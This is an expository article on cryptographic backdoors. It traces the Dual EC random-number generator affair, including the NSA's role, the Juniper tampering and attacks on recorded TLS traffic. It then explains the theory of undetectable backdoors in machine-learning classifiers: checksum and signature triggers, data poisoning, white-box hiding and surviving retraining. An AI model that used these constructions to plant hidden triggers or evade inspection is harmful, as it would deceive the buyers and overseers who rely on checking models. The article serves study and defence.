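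Kristian Gjøsteen had reported a related result to NIST in March 2006. According to Schoenmakers and Sidorenko, his algorithm predicted the generator's next bit with an advantage of 0.0011. Gjøsteen thought the practical impact was modest. But he objected, in a passage quoted by Bernstein and colleagues, that such a flaw would be hard to accept even in a generator made from ordinary ciphers, and that a generator based on number theory should not have it at all. Only a proof of security would justify using such a slow generator, and Schoenmakers and Sidorenko pointed out that the draft standard gave only an informal argument.

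Brown and Gjøsteen's later proof for the full generator needs two assumptions besides decisional Diffie–Hellman. The first is that nobody can tell a random multiple of P from xP, where x is the x-coordinate of a random point. The second is that a shortened x-coordinate looks like a random string, which is false when the generator drops only 16 bits, because the output is then biased. They argue that this failure is harmless when the output is used as a secret key, because an attacker must then predict the bits, not just tell them apart from random bits. They would not use such output as a one-time pad, which is combined directly with a message.

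The bias is not evidence of a backdoor, because the counting test uses neither d nor any property of Q and works equally well if the designer chose Q honestly. But the obvious fix, dropping more bits, would have affected both the bias and the backdoor. Each additional dropped bit reduces the distance from random by a factor of only about 1.4, so the designer would have to drop 78 bits to bring the distance for one block down to 2⁻⁴⁰. That would leave about 2⁷⁷ candidate points. Bernstein and colleagues observe that this change would have closed the backdoor, even though nobody had yet announced that it existed.

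Other ways of removing the bias leave the backdoor in place. Dodis and colleagues use a better encoding of points. Mui and colleagues add a second curve, the quadratic twist, chosen so that every number modulo p is an x-coordinate on one curve or the other. The generator switches between the curves according to two bits of its secret state and outputs whole x-coordinates. Someone who knows the secret number for each curve can still recover the state from about two blocks of output on average.

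NIST made none of these changes and published the standard in June 2006 with the bias intact. Gjøsteen's paper had missed the 1 February deadline for comments, but Bernstein and colleagues found that NIST acted on other comments that arrived as late as 31 March.

### Early questions about Q

The first known question about Q came from John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer and co-author of the standard. In October 2004 he e-mailed Don Johnson, then at the security company Entrust, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop that July, and asked where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". He added that Q could instead have been generated in a standard, reproducible way, but that the NSA had rejected this idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. That private key is the number e, from which its holder can compute d. Kelsey wrote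 in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

Kelsey had little basis for challenging the designers. In an internal draft on how to choose a generator, which Bernstein and colleagues quote, he noted that the passage on Dual EC was at the limit of his competence and asked for help from colleagues with a background in number theory, including people at the NSA. NIST thus relied on the NSA to review a design that the NSA had supplied.

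Two outsiders on the committee, Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone, understood the backdoor. They worked for Certicom, a Canadian company that specialised in elliptic curves, and took part in work on a parallel standard at the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). In January 2005 Certicom filed a provisional patent application that described the backdoor as a possible means of key escrow, an arrangement that lets an authorised third party recover users' keys. The application noted that web servers send suitable random values unencrypted. It also described ways to prevent escrow.

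The US patent office referred the application to the Department of Defense in the spring of 2005 to find out whether it should stay secret. The department recommended against secrecy, and the application became public in July 2006, a month after the standard. Hardly anyone noticed it until December 2013. Soon afterwards, Brown wrote that he had tried to make the possibility known, at first quietly, through the patent and a remark in a March 2006 paper. In the later paper, he and Gjøsteen also warned of what an adversary might do if Q is not random.

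Niels Ferguson also reported the problem to ANSI in 2005, according to Kelsey. The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to be eligible for certification. It did not object to other users generating their own points. NIST then added the instructions for doing so, but kept the rule that denied certification to anyone who followed them.

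Shumow and Ferguson brought the attack to a wide audience in August 2007, in a short talk at the Crypto conference in Santa Barbara. In their slides, they recommended generating a random Q for each instance of the generator. That November, Schneier advised readers not to use Dual EC under any circumstances, but it made little sense to him that anyone would put such an obvious backdoor in a generator so slow that nobody would willingly use it. NIST replied to him in a letter that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would, so it was not withdrawing the algorithm. But a designer who kept d would have left no trace, so the lack of evidence did little to show that nobody had it.

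### The leaks and the withdrawal

In September 2013, after Edward Snowden passed NSA documents to journalists, academic cryptographers learned that Dual EC was still in use. They had considered it dead by the end of 2007. The New York Times reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness and pushed the standard on the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), an effort it described internally as "a challenge in finesse".

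ISO's records fit that account. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved ISO's own draft standard for random number generators, which did not include Dual EC. The United States objected to the entire document and supplied a 153-page replacement, which contained Dual EC with the same P and Q. In 2005, ISO published a standard that included Dual EC.

Bernstein and colleagues say the bigger surprise was how much software still offered Dual EC. It was the default generator in RSA Security's BSAFE library. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made it the default. RSA categorically denied having entered into a secret contract to put a generator it knew to be flawed into its products. Because that denial concerns secrecy and knowledge of the flaw, it leaves open whether RSA took money to make Dual EC the default.

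Some of these claims are much better supported than others. It can be proved that a suitable d exists and that whoever chose Q could have known it. Kelsey has said publicly that the designers were at the NSA. Johnson's e-mail suggests that they started from a private key, but he was passing on what he knew of other people's work. The claim that the NSA planted the weakness on purpose rests on press accounts of memos that the newspapers did not publish. No public document contains d or shows anyone using it.

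NIST said in September 2013 that it would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in a May 2014 talk that the agency wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so ugly and slow. That does not explain the reported payment to RSA, and Bernstein and colleagues knew of no public comment from the agency on the payment or on its objection to a reproducible Q. In January 2015 Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, called the agency's failure to drop support for Dual EC after 2007 regrettable. He referred to the potential for a trapdoor but did not say that one existed.

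According to Project Bullrun, NIST strongly recommended against using Dual EC in September 2013, removed it from a draft revision on 21 April 2014 and published the final revision in June 2015. Its announcement mentioned concerns that the algorithm "might contain a weakness". Kelsey reviewed the episode in two sets of slides, from December 2013 and May 2014, and NIST released many of its internal documents in response to freedom of information requests. As a result of this examination, the e-mail about the private key became public in 2014, almost ten years after Johnson sent it.

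### Using the backdoor on recorded traffic

In his 2014 talk, George also said that he had challenged critics to generate their own parameters and recover real data with them, and that no one had done so. Researchers had posted such a demonstration the month before. *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, by Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, describes attacks that used the researchers' own constants and took between a few seconds and a few hours. It concludes that a sufficiently motivated attacker who knows the trapdoor could decrypt selected traffic.

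The researchers had to reverse engineer three of the four libraries to replace the points. They then ran each library as a web server and worked out which random bytes it sent unencrypted, which it kept secret and in what order it generated them. To test a candidate state, the attacker uses it to compute the server's next secret number, derives the matching public value and compares that with the value the server sent. This check uses only data that crossed the network, so an attacker can record a connection and break it years later.

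An attacker who recovers the generator's state from one connection can also compute the keys of the server's later connections to any client, if the server keeps running without fresh randomness. If the server signs with DSA, a signature scheme that needs a new secret number for each signature, one such number is enough to compute its long-term signing key, which lets the attacker impersonate the server. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 processors would finish most of the attacks within a minute.

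TLS often reveals only 28 consecutive random bytes. This slows the attack on P-256, and on the two larger curves the missing part of a block is far too long to guess. Four extensions to TLS proposed between 2006 and 2010 would have exposed more random bytes. One, Extended Random, had a co-author from the NSA and funding from the Department of Defense. Its stated reason was that public random values should be at least twice as long as the security level, but Bernstein and colleagues consider this requirement unjustified.

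None of these extensions became a standard, although BSAFE offered Extended Random as an option. In internet traffic monitored in 2012, clients requested it in about one connection in 77,000. Neither this figure nor the experiments show whether anyone ever used the backdoor with the official constants.

### How unknown attackers took over Juniper's generator

The clearest case of exploitation involved different constants. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that unknown attackers had added unauthorised code to ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen routers. Many organisations used these routers to run virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted links between distant sites. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, 2016) describes two vulnerabilities. One was a conventional backdoor in the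 password check for remote login. The other was a changed value of Q in ScreenOS's copy of Dual EC, which allowed a passive eavesdropper to decrypt VPN traffic.

According to Paterson (2017), Juniper used a custom value of Q instead of the official one, and unknown people apparently replaced it in 2012 together with the test vectors. With the old vectors, a device that checks its generator against stored answers would have reported an error. The new vectors matched the altered generator, so it would pass this check.

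The replacement locked out anyone who held the key to Juniper's original point, Q. Suppose someone had kept that key, the secret number d for which dQ = P. The attackers installed a different point Q′ with their own number d′, so that d′Q′ = P. Multiplying an output of the new generator by d gives the wrong point and therefore an incorrect prediction. Paterson concludes that Juniper, and possibly others, could passively decrypt customers' traffic and then lost this ability to persons unknown. The first half of that conclusion holds only if someone did keep d.

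Juniper's case shows that the owner of a backdoor key keeps control only if the constants are also protected. The product already contained a hidden mechanism, so the attackers needed only the ability to edit it. They did not have to design one or solve a discrete logarithm. If the generator had had no trapdoor, changing a single public constant would not normally have let them read traffic.

Inspecting the new Q would not have exposed whoever put it there, because it was a point on the curve like the old one. Researchers who examined the firmware after Juniper's patches could see that somebody had changed Q by comparing it with other versions. The comparison could not show who had made the change or who knew the secret number for either point.

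### Constants that anyone can check

Certicom's 2005 application had already described the standard remedy, which is to derive Q from a published seed with a hash function. It also required P to come from such a procedure or to have been fixed beforehand. Otherwise a dishonest designer could generate Q openly, pick a secret d and publish P = dQ. Dual EC takes P from the description of the curve, so only Q needed a seed. By Johnson's account, the NSA had rejected essentially this reproducible method of generating Q.

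A seed would also have made tampering like that at Juniper easier to notice. Anyone could have recomputed Q from the seed and compared it with the value in the firmware. The attackers could have removed a check built into the device, so someone would have had to run it on another machine.

The usual response to constants that a designer could weaken by trying many seeds is to require a seed with an innocent origin, such as the digits of π. But the designer still chooses the procedure for generating the constants. She can use π, e or the cosine of 1, write it in binary in several ways, keep more or fewer digits, pick one of several hash functions, and decide how to continue if the first result is unsuitable. Twenty independent choices between two reasonable options give 2²⁰ possible procedures, just over a million, and she can publish only the one that produces the constants she wants.

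Bernstein, Chou and colleagues demonstrated the problem in their work on manipulating curve standards. They used respectable-looking procedures to construct elliptic curves whose coefficients contained the hexadecimal digits BADA55. The digits are a joke and do not weaken the curves, but the same search could have selected for a secret weakness. Someone who sees only the final procedure cannot tell how many others the designer discarded.

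This objection does not apply to Q in Dual EC, because no point is weak in itself. For other constants, the public can limit the designer's freedom by fixing the whole method for generating them before drawing the seed from a source that nobody controls, such as a public lottery. A buyer could ask for the same procedure for the random numbers used to train a model.

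## Defining an undetectable backdoor in a classifier

A backdoor in a classifier lets whoever holds its key change the classifier's answers, whereas the key to Dual EC lets its holder predict the generator's output. Goldwasser and colleagues define a classifier backdoor by comparing an honest way of producing a model with a dishonest one, and later work builds on their definition.

### Train, Backdoor and Activate

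In the bank example, the loan classifier reads an application and answers 1 for "approve" or −1 for "reject". The definition uses three algorithms, all of which run in polynomial time:

- Train is the honest procedure. It draws labelled examples from the bank's data and returns a classifier h.
- Backdoor is the dishonest procedure. It draws examples from the same data and returns a classifier g together with a backdoor key.
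- Activate takes an application x and the backdoor key, and returns an altered application x′.

The altered application must be close to the original and get the opposite answer, g(x′) = −g(x). "Close" means within a fixed distance γ, in some agreed measure such as the number of fields changed. The backdoor need only work on a stated set of inputs, though ideally it works on every input. If the classifier returns a score between −1 and 1 instead of a verdict, the key holder also gives Activate the extreme she wants, and the altered application must score close to it.

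The alterations to an input must encode a secret that an outsider cannot guess, so the input must be long enough to hold it. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that inputs are longer than the security parameter n. For example, a form with only a few short fields could not hold a 128-bit secret.

The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, whatever the bank's data, the models that Backdoor returns are computationally indistinguishable from those that Train returns. Backdoored models therefore cannot make noticeably more mistakes on ordinary applications, because the bank could then recognise them by counting mistakes. For the same reason, applications that trigger the backdoor must almost never turn up by chance.

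### Three levels of access

Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability separately for three kinds of tester:

- A tester with access to statistics sees only averages over the bank's data, such as the error rate or the share of bad loans approved. The backdoor is undetectable at this level if none of a given collection of averages changes by more than a small stated amount.
- A tester with query access submits applications of her choice and reads the answers. A backdoor that no efficient tester of this kind can detect is black-box undetectable.
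- A tester with full access receives the complete description of the model, including every weight. A backdoor that she cannot efficiently detect either is white-box undetectable.

A tester with query access can estimate the averages by running the classifier on sample applications. As Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) note in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, a tester with full access can check anything that queries could reveal. White-box undetectability therefore implies black-box undetectability, which implies that the averages are nearly unchanged. Two simple backdoors show that neither implication holds in reverse.

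Suppose the honest classifier ignores cents, and the dishonest firm's version approves any application for an amount ending in 37 cents. If only one ordinary application in 100,000 has that ending, the backdoor changes the error rate, or any other average of a quantity between 0 and 1, by at most 0.00001. But a tester with query access can detect the backdoor by submitting a clearly unqualified application with each of the hundred possible endings. The honest classifier rejects all hundred, while the backdoored one approves the one ending in 37.

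The other example is from *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024). The firm writes a secret password into the classifier's code. If the lowest-order bits of an application's numbers contain the password, the classifier gives the answer that the neighbouring bits specify. Otherwise, it works normally.

If the password is a random 128-bit string, a tester who makes T queries finds it with probability at most T/2¹²⁸. Until she does, every answer matches the honest classifier's, so she learns only that her guesses were wrong. After 2⁴⁰ queries, about a trillion, her chance of having found it is at most 2⁻⁸⁸. The backdoor is black-box undetectable, but anyone who reads the code will see the password.

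### The choice of baseline

Undetectability depends on the choice of Train. If Train were defined as "run Backdoor and throw away the key", honest and dishonest models would have exactly the same distribution, like the constants of Dual EC, and every backdoor would be perfectly undetectable. A theorem about undetectability is therefore informative only if its Train resembles how honest suppliers train their models.

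A white-box backdoor can remain undetectable to a buyer who has the training data only if Train also makes random choices. If Train were deterministic, she could run it herself and compare the weights. The random-features construction of Goldwasser and colleagues follows the honest procedure on the honest data and tampers only with the random numbers.

Kalavasis and colleagues use a different baseline, in which an honest supplier trains a network in any way he likes and then obfuscates it before release to protect trade secrets and private training data. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it computes the same function but its workings are hard to understand. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a backdoor can be white-box undetectable among these obfuscated networks. But if the bank expected an ordinary network, the obfuscation alone would look unusual. Goldwasser and colleagues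 make the same objection to earlier work by Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, whose malicious models are obfuscated programs that no natural training algorithm would produce.

The right baseline for an already trained network is unclear, because nobody can write down the distribution of its honest weights. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) construct a baseline by adding random noise to the weights of a clean network. The noise is small enough that, under their assumptions, every noisy copy gives the same label as the original on every input. They show that distinguishing backdoored networks from these copies is as hard as solving a problem believed to be intractable.

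These noisy copies need not resemble the output of any training algorithm, but Choudhary and colleagues argue that this does not matter. A detector that never rejects a harmless network has to accept all the copies, so it can catch the backdoored networks only by telling the two groups apart. This is a good argument against detectors that judge a network only by its behaviour, but it does not cover a buyer who is willing to reject harmless noisy copies too, perhaps because she has the original weights and can see that someone has changed them. Their guarantee is also weaker, because a distinguisher's advantage must shrink towards zero as the network grows but need not become negligible.

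### Non-replicability

A backdoor is non-replicable when seeing backdoored inputs does not help someone who lacks the key make new ones. Without this property, a customer of a firm that sold altered applications might study a few of them and work out how to alter her friends' applications too, and the firm would lose business.

Goldwasser and colleagues formalise this by comparing two adversaries. Both receive the model and try to find two applications within distance γ of each other that get different answers. One of them may also send applications to the key holder and receive the altered versions. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient adversary with this help, some efficient adversary without it has almost the same chance of success:

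Pr[success with examples] − Pr[success without examples] ≤ a negligible amount.

The helped adversary may not submit an altered application that the key holder gave her. Otherwise she could pair it with a slightly different application that does not trigger the backdoor and claim she found the pair herself.

The definition is comparative because many honest models have adversarial examples that anyone can find. If it required that outsiders never find two close inputs with different answers, no backdoor in such a model could satisfy it. The comparison measures only how much seeing the key holder's examples helps an outsider find new ones. If Train guarantees models without adversarial examples, a non-replicable backdoor has the stronger consequence that every input has an adversarial example, but nobody without the key can find one, even after seeing many others.

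Under this comparison, a backdoor with its password written into the code formally counts as non-replicable, which is odd because one altered application reveals the password. But an adversary who has the model can already read the password in the code, so the examples add nothing. Suppose instead that the code contains only a hash of the password and compares it with the hash of the relevant bits in each application. Reading the code no longer reveals the password, but a single altered application still does. If the honest classifier has no adversarial examples, this backdoor is replicable under the formal definition too.

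The firm can fix this by replacing the password with a digital signature on the rest of the application. A signature from one application is not valid on another, so customers cannot reuse it. This makes the backdoor non-replicable but no harder to find, since the code still visibly contains a check that honest training would not produce.

The random-features backdoor has the opposite combination. It is white-box undetectable, but Activate adds the same secret list of numbers to every input. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. The backdoor of Kalavasis and colleagues is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, although only against their obfuscated baseline. All four combinations are therefore possible:

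| Backdoor | Can a reader of the full model detect it? | Do examples show how to make new ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Hashed password | Yes | Yes |
| Signature check | Yes | No |
| Random features | No | Yes |
| Obfuscated network, against an obfuscated baseline | No | No |

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training procedure could have a backdoor with both properties. Kalavasis and colleagues think it unlikely that every training procedure could have one, so they consider only obfuscated networks.

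### Hard cases

Anyone who inspects the model can see the circuit that checks signatures, so this backdoor satisfies every condition except white-box undetectability. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, even someone with the model's full description cannot efficiently find an input on which it differs from the original without the signing key. The bank's engineers could therefore prove that the classifier contains a backdoor without being able to trigger it. But if honest firms routinely included such a circuit and destroyed the signing key, finding the circuit would not prove that anyone held a key, just as the constants of Dual EC do not.

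Data poisoning is a more common way to plant a backdoor. The attacker adds training examples that contain some pattern and labels them all "approve", so the classifier learns to associate the pattern with approval during ordinary training. Choudhary and colleagues describe early attacks that used fixed visible patterns, such as a patch on an image, and later ones whose patterns vary with the input or slightly warp it. A poisoner may control only part of the data and leave the training to an honest firm, whereas the firm in Goldwasser and colleagues' definition controls the whole process.

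Poisoning can satisfy the basic definition of a backdoor, with the pattern as the key, at least for inputs on which the model has learned the association. The averages hardly change if the pattern is rare in ordinary data. Whether a tester can find the backdoor through queries depends on how easy the pattern is to guess. A fixed pattern is easy to copy, so anyone who sees a few altered inputs can make more.

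White-box undetectability fails if the poisoned examples leave a recognisable trace inside the model. Spectral tests can reveal such a trace by finding the directions in which the network's internal values vary most, since poisoned examples may stand apart from the others along them. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude from the success of these tests that backdoors planted by poisoning are probably detectable. Even a poisoned model that passes every known spectral test may fail an efficient test that nobody has tried.

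The most awkward case for the definition is an honest model with ordinary adversarial examples, which can satisfy all the conditions although nobody has tampered with it. Suppose Train produces classifiers so fragile that a public search program can take any application and find a small change that flips the answer. Let Backdoor be Train itself with an empty key, and let Activate be the search program. Activate then does everything the definition requires. Honest and "backdoored" models have the same distribution, so no test can tell them apart. The backdoor is also non-replicable, because an adversary who has seen no backdoored inputs can run the same program.

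### What the key holder gains

The fragile model meets the definition because the key holder is not required to do better than an adversary without the key. Goldwasser and colleagues argue, however, that their backdoors are more powerful than ordinary adversarial examples. For inputs with d coordinates, they estimate that using the random-features backdoor requires a change of about d^ε, where ε can be any small positive number, while a natural adversarial example requires a change of about √d. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, these are roughly 2.5 and 100, ignoring constant factors.

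However, √d comes from geometric results showing that a random input usually lies within about that distance of a point where the label changes. Those results do not rule out much closer points or show how hard those points are to find. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that an efficient adversary without the key can outperform the key holder of the random-features backdoor, crediting the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. If so, that backdoor may also be non-replicable under the formal definition, even though a single example reveals the key.

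The gap closes when honest models have no adversarial examples within distance γ. If an outsider could efficiently find one in a backdoored model, her search would be a distinguisher, because it would sometimes succeed on backdoored models and never on honest ones. White-box undetectability rules out such a distinguisher, so an efficient outsider has at most a negligible chance of finding an adversarial example.

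For other models, the definition needs an extra condition. Bogdanov and colleagues give one for a different kind of backdoor, one that makes clearly different inputs produce almost the same output. They require that every efficient adversary who has the full model but no key have only a negligible chance of getting two outputs within a stated distance of each other. They consider the backdoor meaningful only if the key holder can bring outputs closer together than that distance.

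The definition of undetectability also does not cover what happens once the model is in use. A distinguisher receives the model but not the applications that customers later submit. If the firm had used the hashed password, a bank that kept these applications might notice the same 128 bits in the records of unrelated people.

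## Backdoors that no query can find

Goldwasser and colleagues first build a simple backdoor from a checksum that spreads a secret across the whole input. It uses no cryptography, but a tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers still can't find it. They then replace the checksum with a digital signature, so that only the holder of the signing key can use the backdoor, even if others can read the model.

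### A secret checksum

The dishonest firm divides the coordinates of an input into n groups and picks a random secret bit for each. For every group, the backdoored network counts the coordinates that are zero or positive and records 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. If all n results match the secret bits, the network takes its answer from the sign of one designated coordinate. Otherwise it answers as the original network would.

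Suppose an input has six coordinates in three groups, (3, −2), (5, 1) and (−4, −7), and the secret pattern is 1, 0, 1. The counts of positive coordinates are 1, 2 and 0, so the results are 1, 0, 0, and only the third doesn't match the pattern. The key holder corrects it by changing −7 to 7. If the first coordinate is the designated one, the network now outputs "approve", because 3 is positive. To get "reject", she would also change 3 to −3, and then −2 to 2 so that the first group still gives 1.

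She needs at most n + 1 changes, one for each group and one for the designated coordinate. Goldwasser and colleagues have in mind an n of perhaps 2,048 and inputs with far more coordinates than that. Each change flips a coordinate's sign but keeps its magnitude, so the alteration is small only if the coordinates are small.

A tester who doesn't know the pattern can only find it by guessing. Each group of a fixed input matches its secret bit with probability 1/2, so the input matches all n secret bits with probability 2⁻ⁿ. As with the 128-bit password, each failed query rules out only one pattern, so T queries find the pattern with probability at most T/2ⁿ.

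With n = 256, there are about 10⁷⁷ patterns. A trillion queries have about a 10⁻⁶⁵ chance of finding the right one. Even a billion queries a second for the age of the universe would have less than a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance.

This bound needs no unproved assumption. It limits the number of queries but not the tester's computing power, so the checksum is black-box undetectable even if every cryptographic scheme turns out to be breakable.

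Its weakness is that the secret sits inside the network. Anyone who inspects the network can find the part that computes the checksum, read the pattern and use the backdoor. An outsider who has only altered inputs can also learn the secret, given enough of them. These inputs all satisfy the same n conditions on odd and even counts, which are linear equations in bits, so the outsider can solve for the groups and the pattern by Gaussian elimination.

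### From checksum to signature

To keep others from using the backdoor, the firm needs a condition that the network can check but only the key holder can meet. A digital signature provides one. The firm puts the verification key in the model and keeps the signing key as the backdoor key.

The model treats its input, a string of bits, as three parts: the bulk of the application w, a single bit y, and a block σ as long as a signature. It then computes

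- (−1)ʸ, if σ is a valid signature on (w, y)
- the original model's answer, otherwise.

The key holder sets y to 0 to get an application approved or to 1 to get it rejected, then signs (w, y) and writes the signature into σ. She leaves w unchanged and, if the signature has n bits, changes at most n + 1 bits. These must be bits she can set without anyone objecting, such as the low-order digits of many numerical fields.

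Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if strongly unforgeable signature schemes exist, every training procedure has a backdoor of this kind that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable. In a strongly unforgeable scheme, outsiders cannot efficiently forge a signature on a new message or produce a second signature on a message that the key holder has already signed.

The proof of undetectability shows that a successful tester could be used to forge signatures. The backdoored and original models give the same answer to every query that does not contain a valid signature. A tester can therefore tell them apart only if she submits a valid signature, and her advantage is at most the probability that she does. Building the backdoored model requires the verification key but not the signing key, so a forger who has only the verification key can build it. She runs the tester on it, checks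 each query with the verification key, and keeps the first valid signature. If the tester had an advantage of 0.01, the forger would succeed with probability at least 0.01, which is impossible if the signature scheme is secure.

Non-replicability needs a second argument, because here the adversary also receives altered applications from the key holder. She must find two applications that are close together but get different answers, without using any that the key holder gave her. If either contained a valid signature, it would be a new message-signature pair, and therefore a forgery. The signatures must be strongly unforgeable, because under ordinary unforgeability she might turn a signature she had received into a different one on the same application and present the result as her own.

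So, except with negligible probability, her two applications contain no signatures, and the original model also treats them differently. It remains to show that she could have found them without the key holder's examples. An adversary without examples can generate her own pair of keys, replace the model's verification key with the new one, and run the first adversary on this modified copy. Whenever the first adversary asks for an altered application, the second makes one with her own signing key. The final pair of applications contains no signatures under either key, so the real model also treats them differently. The first adversary therefore gained nothing from the examples that the second could not produce alone.

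### Why one-way functions are enough

Leslie Lamport's one-time signature scheme builds signatures from a one-way function. For each bit of the message, the signer picks two random strings, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes the function's output on both. To sign, she reveals the string that corresponds to each bit of her message. Anyone can check the signature by applying the function to the revealed strings and comparing the results with the published values. To sign a different message, a forger needs at least one string that the signer did not reveal, and she has to invert the function to find it.

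Lamport's scheme is safe for only one message. Moni Naor and Moti Yung, one of the founders of kleptography, and later John Rompel did the work that led from one-way functions to signatures on any number of messages. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* draws the consequence that these backdoors are possible as long as any kind of cryptography is. (A few methods, such as the one-time pad, do not depend on one-way functions.)

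Backdoored random number generators require a stronger cryptographic assumption than the signature backdoor, because they yield public-key encryption, which nobody knows how to build from an arbitrary one-way function. The requirements differ because a backdoored generator has to be indistinguishable from an honest one even to someone who knows its algorithm and constants, whereas the signature backdoor only has to stay hidden from someone making queries.

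### What a reader of the model can see

The forger in the undetectability proof builds the entire backdoored model, so the proof would still work if she gave the tester the model's full description instead of answering queries. So even someone who reads the code and weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the two models differ. The checksum has neither this property nor non-replicability.

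The backdoor is still not white-box undetectable, because the signature check is visible in the model's description. An algorithm that searches the description for such a check can tell backdoored models from clean ones with an advantage of almost 1, and anyone who finds the check can disconnect it.

Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the check. Michael Kim, one of the four, told Quanta Magazine that it might be a few lines of Python attached to the network. The check can also be a neural network. Any signature scheme can be modified so that the signature includes a transcript of its own verification. The verifier then only has to test, in parallel, whether each step follows from the one before, and confirm that all the steps pass. This takes a fixed number of layers, regardless of the size of the model. Four layers are enough for certain lattice-based signatures, so adding the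 check to a classifier that already has at least four does not make it deeper.

Goldwasser and colleagues expect these lattice versions to look more like naturally trained networks, but do not prove that anyone would mistake them for one. In his master's thesis, *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models* (2025), van Harskamp reports building a plain version and a disguised one. With full access to the model, the plain version was easy to detect as a separate function. He considers the disguised version hard to spot because it consists mainly of matrix operations, like the rest of the model. This is a judgement about human readers, and it does not rule out detection by an algorithm. Kalavasis and colleagues use program obfuscation to provably hide the check, under the different baseline described earlier.

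### Inputs that are not bits

The signature theorem treats inputs as strings of bits, while most neural networks accept arbitrary numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest several ways to read numbers as bits, such as letting the sign of each number stand for a bit. This works if the network computes signs exactly, as threshold units do by outputting 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a certain level and 0 otherwise.

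Modern networks more often use ReLU units, which output the weighted sum when it is positive and 0 when it is negative. The output of a ReLU network changes continuously with its input, so it cannot jump from 0 to 1. As the input moves from a string of bits with output 0 to one with output 1, the output passes through intermediate values, which can reveal information that the outputs on strings of bits would not.

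Shamir gives a small example in his slides *Deep Neural Cryptography*. The unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) outputs 1 on the bits 1, 0, 1 and 0 on the other seven combinations. A tester who can only submit bits learns almost nothing until she happens to try 1, 0, 1, and for a hidden string of n bits she needs on the order of 2ⁿ queries. If she can submit any numbers and see the unit's output, n queries suffice. For each query, she sets every input to 0.5 and then adds n to a different one. The output is positive exactly when the hidden bit at that position is 1. In the example, (3.5, 0.5, 0.5) gives 2.5, (0.5, 3.5, 0.5) gives 0 and (0.5, 0.5, 3.5) gives 2.5, so the hidden bits are 1, 0, 1. She could recover a 256-bit pattern with 256 such queries, whereas a trillion queries restricted to bits would almost certainly miss it.

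The checksum resists this attack as long as it uses threshold units, which keep only the signs. A signature check contains no secret to leak, but a ReLU version might accept some list of fractional values that is not a signature, and unforgeability does not cover such lists. Finding one would let anyone use the backdoor without the key, and would let a tester detect it.

*Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the slides, gives a provable repair. As Shamir describes it, the modified network rejects any signature with a value between 0.33 and 0.66, which is too near the middle to count as a bit. Anyone who can find an accepted list of numbers can then find a valid signature in bits. The repair adds a constant number of layers and a number of units proportional to the input's length. The theorem therefore carries over to ReLU networks, but only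 if the firm builds the check carefully.

The risk is real, at least for ciphers. Gerault and colleagues recovered the secret key from a straightforward ReLU version of the AES-128 cipher in every trial. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, report an attack on the repaired version that exploits floating-point arithmetic, in which computers use rounded numbers in place of exact real numbers. They attacked a cipher containing a secret key rather than a signature check, but a proof about exact real numbers doesn't rule out this kind of attack on either.

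### Persistence under gradient descent

Buyers often continue to train a model on their own data, usually by gradient descent. This method uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. For each weight, it calculates how the loss would respond to a tiny change in that weight alone. Together, these responses form the gradient, and the method moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

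Most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive such training without any special design. The buyer cannot produce a valid signature, so the check outputs "invalid" on all her data. If the last unit of the check is a threshold or ReLU unit, tiny changes to the weights inside the check normally don't change that output. The gradient for those weights is then zero, so training does not change them.

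Goldwasser and colleagues prove more generally that any network of threshold units can be turned into one that computes the same function but has a gradient of exactly zero for every loss that depends on its answers. Gradient descent therefore never changes the new network's weights, however long it runs. The new network has one more layer and about three times as many units.

The construction places three copies of the network side by side and adds a unit that outputs the majority of their answers. Changing one weight inside a copy can affect only that copy's vote, and the other two still form the same majority. If the changed weight is in the majority unit instead, the three votes still agree, so their sum is either 0 or 3. The unit compares that sum with a threshold of 1.5, and any threshold above 0 and below 3 would give the same result. The weight on a single vote can likewise move from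 1 to anything above −0.5 without affecting the answer. A small change to any single weight therefore leaves the output the same, so every entry of the gradient is zero.

The theorem is weaker in practice than it sounds. Threshold units jump between 0 and 1, so even without the copies, almost no tiny change to a threshold network's weights changes its output. The copies matter only for weights that sit exactly at a jump. Because of these jumps, practitioners do not train threshold networks by ordinary gradient descent. A buyer who tried it on the tripled network would notice that her training had no effect, which would be suspicious. The signature check alone is harder to notice, because the classifier beside it keeps learning normally.

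The proof also covers only changes to one weight at a time, which is all a gradient measures. Adding random noise to every weight can change two votes at once. Weight decay, a common training method that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, depends on the weights and not on the answers, so its gradient is not zero.

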